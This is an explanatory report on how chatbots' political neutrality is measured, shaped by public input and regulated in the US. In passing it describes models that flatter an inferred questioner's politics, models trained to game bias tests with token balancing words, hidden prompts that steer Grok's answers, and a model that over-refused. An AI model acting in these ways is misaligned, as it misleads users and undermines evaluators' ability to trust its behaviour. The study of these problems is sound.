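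| Answer | Approval from supporters of the death penalty | Approval from opponents | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to take sides | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| Presents both sides | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Reports the research on deterrence | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Argues for keeping it | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.27 | Yes |

The refusal is perfectly balanced, but people on both sides prefer the answer that presents both views, so that answer wins. The report on deterrence loses even though every sentence in it may be true, so a company that trained a chatbot on approval alone could teach it to leave out unwelcome findings. Stray and colleagues studied only disputes about values. They expect opponents to catch each other's falsehoods but have not tested this on factual disputes.

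The researchers tested the definition by having 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to 200 questions, adapted from Reddit posts, on 20 issues. When GPT-5.4 was told to write a short paragraph for each side, its average approval was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. This format came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4's averages were 0.60 and 0.72. Grok's ordinary answers had almost no gap in approval between the two sides, but on 19 of the 20 issues, one side rated another answer higher and the other side rated it no lower.

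Balance lowered approval only slightly on average, since even an answer written entirely from people's own side scored only about 0.75. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer also included the other side. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Agreement that an answer was "fair" fell by no more than 2% on average when the answer was balanced, a smaller drop than for approval, so testers who ask about fairness will find that balance has less effect than those who ask about approval.

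### OpenAI's test and Anthropic's paired prompts

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, the company wrote a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. Among the questions about the US border, the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

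GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing without a good reason. The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

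The score measures how much bias the grader finds, not which side the bias favours. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That comparison depends on the two kinds of question being equally provocative, a judgement OpenAI made when it wrote them.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, homework and computer code. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

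Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests chatbots with pairs of opposing requests, such as persuasive essays for and against the same policy. The company wrote 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, compares the two answers' depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A chatbot that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Meta's Llama 4 scored lowest, at 66%.

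Two other measures are how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, in 46% of answers. A model can therefore score high on Anthropic's main measure of even-handedness while usually giving only the side the user asked for.

The two companies would judge some chatbots differently. A chatbot that matched the anger of every angry user, left or right, could do well on even-handedness because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI would mark it down in both cases for amplifying the user's view. Neither company accepts refusing to answer as a general way to be neutral.

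Several of the companies' choices affect the scores. OpenAI took its topics mainly from the platforms of the major US parties and from American cultural disputes, although it says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Anthropic also concentrated on American politics. It gave every pair of prompts equal weight, so an obscure topic counts as much as abortion. It ran Claude with a system prompt that asked for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts. Gemini still scored highest of the three, but GPT-5 might have scored higher with the instructions that ChatGPT users get.

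The choice of grader had less effect, though it did matter for Llama 4, where the graders disagreed most. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. As in the death penalty example, such an answer could be considered either neutral or a polite refusal, and here the result depended on how the grader interpreted the instructions.

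### Outside tests on American questions

*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes a study by political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 head-to-head comparisons. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw a left lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions, so the perceived slant varied considerably by question.

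The Washington Post tested six newer models in June 2026 and classified each answer as giving only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

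Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Its answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning, in line with Elon Musk's position. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention on selected topics. xAI's record of editing Grok's prompts makes this plausible, but the answer alone is not enough to tell whether it came from an instruction or from training.

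### A Swedish test with a different ranking

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports very different results. Six weeks before the Swedish election of September 2026, the researchers began sending six models requests to write speeches, opinion pieces, social media posts and similar texts in Swedish. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings, which made 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in all. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five categories, from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, and set refusals aside.

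The researchers scored each text from +2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against) and averaged the scores to get a model's position on a proposal. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its position was therefore (2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also differed from the other models on migration, where it favoured making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 against an average of −0.03.

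The researchers compared these positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), therefore reports no preference for any party.

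That conclusion may result partly from how the scores were calculated. The party positions could only be +2, +1, −1 or −2. A chatbot that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every proposal, which is one point from a party that mildly agrees and two from one that strongly agrees. It would therefore seem closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever they were.

The supposedly neutral framing also seems to have encouraged agreement. One of the study's examples is an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which most people would take as a request to argue for the euro. No model opposed any proposal in most of its neutrally framed texts. On average, the five models other than Grok leaned in favour of both a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite political directions. The comparisons between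 models are more reliable because every model was given the same wording.

### Why the tests disagree

The order of the models changes from test to test:

| Model family | Even-handedness, Anthropic, 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, Washington Post, June 2026 | Proposals with mostly neutral texts, Chalmers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 97% | 7% | 43 of 107 |
| Grok | 96% | 40% | 9 of 107 |
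| Claude | 94–95% | 43% | 31 of 107 |
| GPT | 89% | 80% | 77 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 70% | 11 of 107 |

GPT did worst in the Post's test and best in the Swedish one, though the versions differed. Answer length is one likely reason. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a news summary, reports that the Post allowed only 30 words per answer, while the Swedish researchers allowed several hundred. A model that would normally explain both sides may pick one when space is short. Gemini nearly always included both sides, so the limit made balance harder but not impossible. The Post published its code, so anyone could rerun the questions without the limit to see how much it matters.

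Multiple-choice questionnaires restrict models even more. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. *Large Means Left* (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German online guide that matches voters to parties, and found a left lean in every open model it tested. The Swedish researchers took most of their proposals from similar guides but asked for written texts instead of agreement or disagreement. They also studied a different country and different models, so their milder result can't be attributed to the format alone.

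A model can also infer from a questionnaire who is probably asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three standard political questionnaires. On 500 partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the same questions began with "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%.

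Törnberg and Schimmel think the models were already tailoring their answers to a questioner they inferred was left-leaning. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. They also said this person wanted the Democratic answer on 75% of a set of 30 highly partisan questions. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its answers, and the shift to the left could be small because the models had little room to move further in that direction. The large shift to the right is harder to explain away, so a score from one questionnaire that doesn't identify the questioner is a poor guide to what a conservative user will see.

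Whether an answer seems neutral also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues compare their results with a similar American study, in which every model leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that Sweden's politics are further left on issues such as tax and welfare, so a text that sounds Democratic in the United States may sound moderate in Sweden. A company that measures neutrality only against American parties therefore sets the American political centre as the standard for users in every other country.

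The outside tests agree more on American questions than they do across the full table. GPT leaned left in the Stanford–Dartmouth study, the Post's test, and Stray and colleagues' survey, where it had the largest gap of the five companies' models. This is fairly good evidence of a real lean, since the three teams used different questions and two relied on human judges.

### The bare model, the product and its memory

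Most testers query models through an API, an interface for programmers, which leaves out much of the finished product, including the system prompt, which can visibly change the answers. In the Stanford–Dartmouth study, a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the left lean that people perceived, particularly among Republicans. Instructions can also add a slant. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude configure it to express their own views, so Anthropic's test does not show how those businesses' chatbots behave.

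Consumer chatbots may also remember earlier conversations. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), tested the effect of this memory in 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races, and took part in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much the answers varied under the same setting. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

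Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory had been on. A personalised answer differed from an unpersonalised one by about 0.1 points more than two unpersonalised answers differed from each other. On average, the answers moved towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone barely changed.

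These results are preliminary, and the effect is small. It is much smaller than the swings in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, probably because an account's history is a much weaker signal than a sentence declaring the user's party. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a user's name and rough location, so the comparison may understate the full effect of personalisation.

Even a small effect is a problem for audits that report an average. If Democrats' answers move 0.1 points to the left and Republicans' answers move 0.1 points to the right, the average doesn't change. An auditor would report no change even though each side received news slightly more favourable to its views. Fisher and colleagues use the term "uniform neutrality" for giving similar answers regardless of who is asking. Personalisation works against this by design.

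### Human and AI judges

AI judges are cheap and consistent enough to grade the Swedish study's 146,350 usable texts, but they can be consistently wrong. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A judge that made these errors would exaggerate a chatbot's left lean and miss some of its right lean. This is a greater concern for the Princeton study, whose judges rated partisan direction, than for Anthropic's test, whose grader compared two answers. The Swedish researchers prepared 540 texts for two people to code independently, but had not finished that check when they published.

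Human judges can say whether an answer seems slanted to them, but they may not know whether it is accurate or complete. An answer that omits an important argument may seem fair to readers who have never heard the argument. The Decoder raises the opposite worry about the Post's test, where some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. A chatbot that declined to argue for those positions would look biased if neutrality means presenting both sides, but neutral if it means following the evidence.

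### When a company trains towards its own test

A company that writes the definition of neutrality, the questions and the grader's instructions can improve its score by training the model to satisfy them. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, and it based the reference answers on its own rules for ChatGPT. Anthropic rewards Claude in training for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The main grader in Anthropic's evaluation was also a Claude model, so its grades may favour answers with those traits.

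Training a model to meet a definition of neutrality is reasonable if the definition is good, since that is how a company would fix a real fault. But the model may learn only to show signs of balance. For example, Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives looks for words such as "however" and "although". A model could add a sentence containing one of them to every essay without treating the other side any better.

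Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have already tuned their models against various neutrality tests in response to the US government's demand for neutral AI. They complain that the companies' tests are proprietary, opaque and never checked against people's judgements. That criticism is too harsh on Anthropic, which published its prompts and grader instructions and compared its grading with human grading, though only for consistency. Once the questions are public, however, any company can train on them, which makes a high score weaker evidence of how a model handles other questions.

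An outside tester could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, have people from each side of an issue rate the answers, and send the questions through ordinary accounts with memory both on and off. Repeating this test for every new model would be slow and expensive. Stray and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which software imitates the survey respondents. If a company trained a chatbot on that software's ratings, the software would become a reward model, and the chatbot could learn to give answers that the simulated public rates highly, even if the real public would not.

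The companies largely choose their own standard until independent tests have more influence. A co-author of the Stanford–Dartmouth study argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that technology executives are "effectively left to decide" their models' ideological direction. That may produce a healthy range of chatbots with different politics, or it may let a few owners' preferences reach most of the public.

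## AI rules written with public input

Companies that test their own chatbots for neutrality also write the rules those chatbots are meant to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a document it calls a constitution. Each has run an experiment in which about a thousand members of the public helped draft or revise such rules.

### The Model Spec and the constitution

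Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around underlying values such as faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice, so the earlier versions are probably still a fair guide to the rules on politics.

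OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the operator's instructions, the user's requests and finally a set of loose guidelines. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a model should abandon it only when an operator or user explicitly asks. OpenAI argues that this requirement keeps any change of stance transparent. It does when the user makes the request, but an operator can make it in a system prompt that the user never sees. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through such hidden instructions.

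Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October revision also added guidance on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. This could affect political answers, since ChatGPT already leans slightly towards a user's own party when its memory is on.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer one, in which the company explains its reasoning to Claude in ordinary prose. The company asks Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not to volunteer opinions, much as a civil servant would. Anthropic's staff wrote this constitution too, with comments from outside experts.

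The 2023 principles were used in training through a method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Many such choices become the training signal. OpenAI uses several methods to train its models to follow the Spec and doesn't publish the full details. Outsiders can compare a rule with a model's answers, but they can't trace the rule to the examples used to train the model on it.

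Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, mainly by having a company's own model judge answers against that company's document. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Spec but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, but in October 2026 OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it was exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

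### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the US public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's data did not let them match by race. They also screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT around then, so the filter may have excluded many people whom chatbots would later affect.

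Participants voted on statements in Polis, as in Bowling Green. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own, which reduced duplicates. The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, hateful or unclear statements, and requests that training on principles could not fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anyone. This kept the idea out of the constitution regardless of how many people supported it.

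To choose among the rest, the researchers multiplied the share of one opinion group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. Polis had found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Suppose the larger group makes up 65% of participants, and a principle has the support of 95% of that group and 75% of the smaller one. It scores 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71. A principle that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second principle would get in, even though the first has more support overall (88% against 86%).

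The researchers based that cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, in which they counted 95 separate ideas. They took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too, to keep the two documents comparable and the training likely to work.

Three researchers then independently merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by discussion. They reworded the results as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it, but it also discarded a possible sign of how much people cared. The researchers left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

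About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

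On political opinion surveys, neither model was more politically slanted than the other. But the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, and several of their principles called for balanced information on all sides of an issue, but they had not voted for refusals. Training seems to have turned a popular but vague principle into one particular kind of neutrality, declining to answer.

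The comparison is good evidence that changing the constitution changes a model, but weaker evidence that the public got what it asked for. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

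### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people to judge answers rather than write principles. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read OpenAI's Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 invented requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the requests, and its models wrote the answers.

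The company then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may reflect the model's earlier training on data related to human preferences rather than support for the Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

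OpenAI tried two ways of turning these gaps into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, which one person couldn't do with responses from a million people. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference.

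OpenAI staff reviewed proposals from both methods internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal. OpenAI says a change was less likely to succeed if it affected rules with more authority. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the wording of an adopted change on political content. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording makes clear that content for a broad audience is acceptable even if it concerns a specific politician, party or campaign. A user could therefore expect help writing a speech against a named senator. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that changes based on the survey entered the Spec on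 12 September 2025.

Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI turned this down too, citing the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had worked out safeguards.

The decision on tailored content is defensible. Participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider what would happen if every campaign used the same feature. The British persuasion experiments suggest the danger is smaller, since personal data barely made the chatbots more persuasive. But tailoring would also let a campaign make different promises to different voters with little risk that the voters would find out. The survey didn't include these arguments, so it can't show whether they would have changed participants' minds.

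Even the adopted change gives campaigns less freedom than it seems to. OpenAI consulted the public about the Spec, but its separate usage policy also limits what campaigns may do with the models' output. That policy forbids anyone to use the models to create campaign emails and texts at scale, or individualised campaign messages, even if a person checks them before they go out.

### The 2026 follow-up

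*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to study why people preferred some answers. Participants had rated ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. When the question was whether universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants tended to want arguments on both sides and no hint that poorer people are lazy.

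The researchers produced a full version that keeps conflicting criteria and a core version that has up to four compatible criteria per request. Language models did much of the sorting, and people reviewed it. The core version is easier to use, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The formula for the full version also favours criteria that more people rated, because it multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. A criterion that 16 people rate 8 on average contributes 8 × 2 = 16 points before the final scaling, while a new criterion rated 8 only by the person who wrote it contributes 8. Participants never saw each other's additions, so they couldn't support someone else's good new idea, whereas on Polis they could have.

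To check the method, the researchers had 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Given two answers, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the scores are a poor guide to what any one person prefers. They are a fair guide to what a crowd prefers, matching the whole crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time.

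The division of labour in the three projects was as follows:

| Choice | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI's survey, 2025 | CoVal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Questions | Researchers wrote the seed statements and participants wrote the rest | OpenAI | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria |
| The public's part | Votes on statements | Rankings of answers, with reasons | Ratings of criteria |
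| Filtering | Researchers, partly by vote score | Researchers and AI models | AI models, with human review |
| Translation | Researchers reworded the principles and a model applied them | OpenAI wrote the new rules and trains models on them | OpenAI offers the criteria mainly for research |
| Final veto | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

### Whether advisory input is worth having

Supporters argue mainly that public input makes the rules more legitimate. A chatbot's default answers reach hundreds of millions of people who never chose the staff who wrote its rules. OpenAI says that the choice of values for AI "requires societal deliberation and collective input". Huang and colleagues add that people may accept rules they dislike if the process was fair. That defence depends on how much of the process the public can see. Huang and colleagues published their data and the code they used to build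 the constitution, so critics can check nearly every step up to training. OpenAI also released its survey data, but it conducted its internal review in private, and it concedes that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

Public input can also reveal disagreements that a company's staff have overlooked. People who work together may all read a rule the same way and not notice that it is ambiguous. OpenAI's rule on persuasive political content was unclear about named politicians, and the survey led the company to clarify it. This doesn't require a perfectly representative sample, because even a few confused readers can show that a rule is unclear.

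Sample size matters more when a company claims to know what the public wants. A thousand people can be enough to estimate opinion in one country, but the same number spread over 19 countries, with a third in the United States, leaves an average of about 37 people in each of the others. In CoVal, an average of about 17 people rated the criteria for each request, and a 10–7 split could easily be due to chance. OpenAI could afford larger samples, which would fix this, but they wouldn't help people who can't read English.

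A more serious objection is that Anthropic's process protected only minorities large and united enough to form their own opinion group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair because the software formed two groups from voting patterns and the scoring formula required support from both. But if a minority makes up 5% of each group and all its members reject a principle that everyone else supports, the principle still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

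In one CoVal case, it is hard to say which minority needs protection. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Of the four core criteria, one calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires the answer to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Both passed a selection process meant to keep only compatible criteria. The affirmation may reassure a gay child, but it overrides the beliefs of a religious parent who disagrees.

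A company can respond by exempting some rights from any vote, as OpenAI does with its root rules. Someone still has to choose those rights, and at present the company does.

The public also has no way to make a company act on its advice. OpenAI listed four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and credited the collective alignment project only in the first. The company says other forms of public feedback have influenced many changes. It could make the public's influence easier to check by running the survey before each major revision and publishing a reply to every proposal with majority support. OpenAI could still refuse a proposal under such a rule, but it would have to explain why to the people it surveyed.

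## Government rules on political output in the United States and China

A company can reject what the public asks for in a survey about its chatbot's rules more easily than it can refuse a government. The US government chooses which models its agencies buy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has proposed treating hidden political steering of a chatbot as deception. In China, a company must satisfy regulators before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

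### Two principles for models that US agencies buy

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, so a company can still sell a different model to everyone else. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, wrote *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to tell agencies how to apply the order. Officials usually call this memorandum M-26-04.

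The order contains two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

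That exception leaves room for a model whose politics are disclosed. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital-rights groups, quote a passage of the order that lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt. The rule also covers only what developers do "intentionally", so a developer that reused a popular fine-tuning dataset without checking its politics would not have broken it, however far the model leaned.

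The order also names ideas that the administration objects to, including "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". American conservatives are the usual critics of all five, so the order's examples of bias reflect the objections of one political side.

Every vendor must give the agency an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. These cards typically summarise the training, known risks and test scores. If its planned use calls for more information, for example when the public will use the model, an agency can also request system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. Such information can also include changes made to comply with the rules of any other government, which would include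 Colorado and the European Union as well as China.

Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. This protects trade secrets but limits the evidence available to an agency that suspects a slant. The agency could read the system prompt and a description of the training, but it would probably not get copies of the model saved at each stage, which could show where the slant began.

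Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. They must put the requirements in new contracts and, where practicable, should add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

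Vought sets no passing score for neutrality, so each agency has to decide whether a vendor's results are good enough. Companies' scores depend heavily on the test.

### What the Energy Department put in its contracts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the two principles into a contract clause. If the department buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions about energy policy, for example, the chatbot's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for this, where feasible with pairs of opposing prompts like those Anthropic uses.

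The contractor must recheck compliance every year and warn the department before making changes that could affect the chatbot's neutrality, such as new training data or content filters. If the department reasonably concludes that the contractor has materially broken the clause, it can send a written notice with a deadline for fixing the problem at the contractor's expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, switch off some functions, record the failure for future bids or end the contract.

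The clause goes further than the executive order, which forbids developers to encode partisan judgements on purpose. Under the clause, the system must not systematically favour or disfavour any viewpoint by default, whether or not anyone intended it to. But a contractor could then break the neutrality requirement by meeting the one on truth, and the clause gives neither requirement priority. For example, an accurate answer about global warming disadvantages the view that human activity has nothing to do with it.

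The clause also leaves unclear who writes the test. It refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that the contractor, the government or both write the questions. A contractor could tune the chatbot to pass questions it wrote itself. If a department wrote them, it would be defining neutrality for a chatbot that answers questions about that department's policies.

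For now, the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, the kind used to run the national laboratories. The department says research raises complications, and it has promised separate guidance.

### The FTC's case that hidden steering is deception

A proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would apply to chatbots that ordinary consumers use. It began with another executive order, from December 2025, in which Trump told the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) announced a draft in July, after a 2–0 vote. The draft explains how the agency would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, to AI.

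According to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, the FTC reasons that companies in effect promise users the best available answer when they advertise AI tools. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers that serve their own goals, limited only by what the technology can do. A company that steers answers towards a goal users did not ask for and would not expect has probably misled them about something that matters. The FTC cites data suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.

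Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is concerned with intentional steering, not with hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. But a company could still deceive people by misstating how often its model hallucinates.

According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company that wants its model to pursue another goal could avoid liability by disclosing that goal repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. A company could not defend hidden steering by pointing to a state law that required the steering. The FTC's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which the agency says appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's ideological objectives.

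Grok is a useful test of the theory. xAI has marketed it as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", but in February 2025 its hidden prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A specific promise and a written instruction that contradicts it are about the best evidence the FTC could get. But xAI blamed an employee for acting without permission, so the two sides could still argue about whether the company itself had steered the answers. If a slant came from training, the FTC would have no written instruction to quote and would need internal records to show that anyone intended it.

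### Objections to a government test of accuracy

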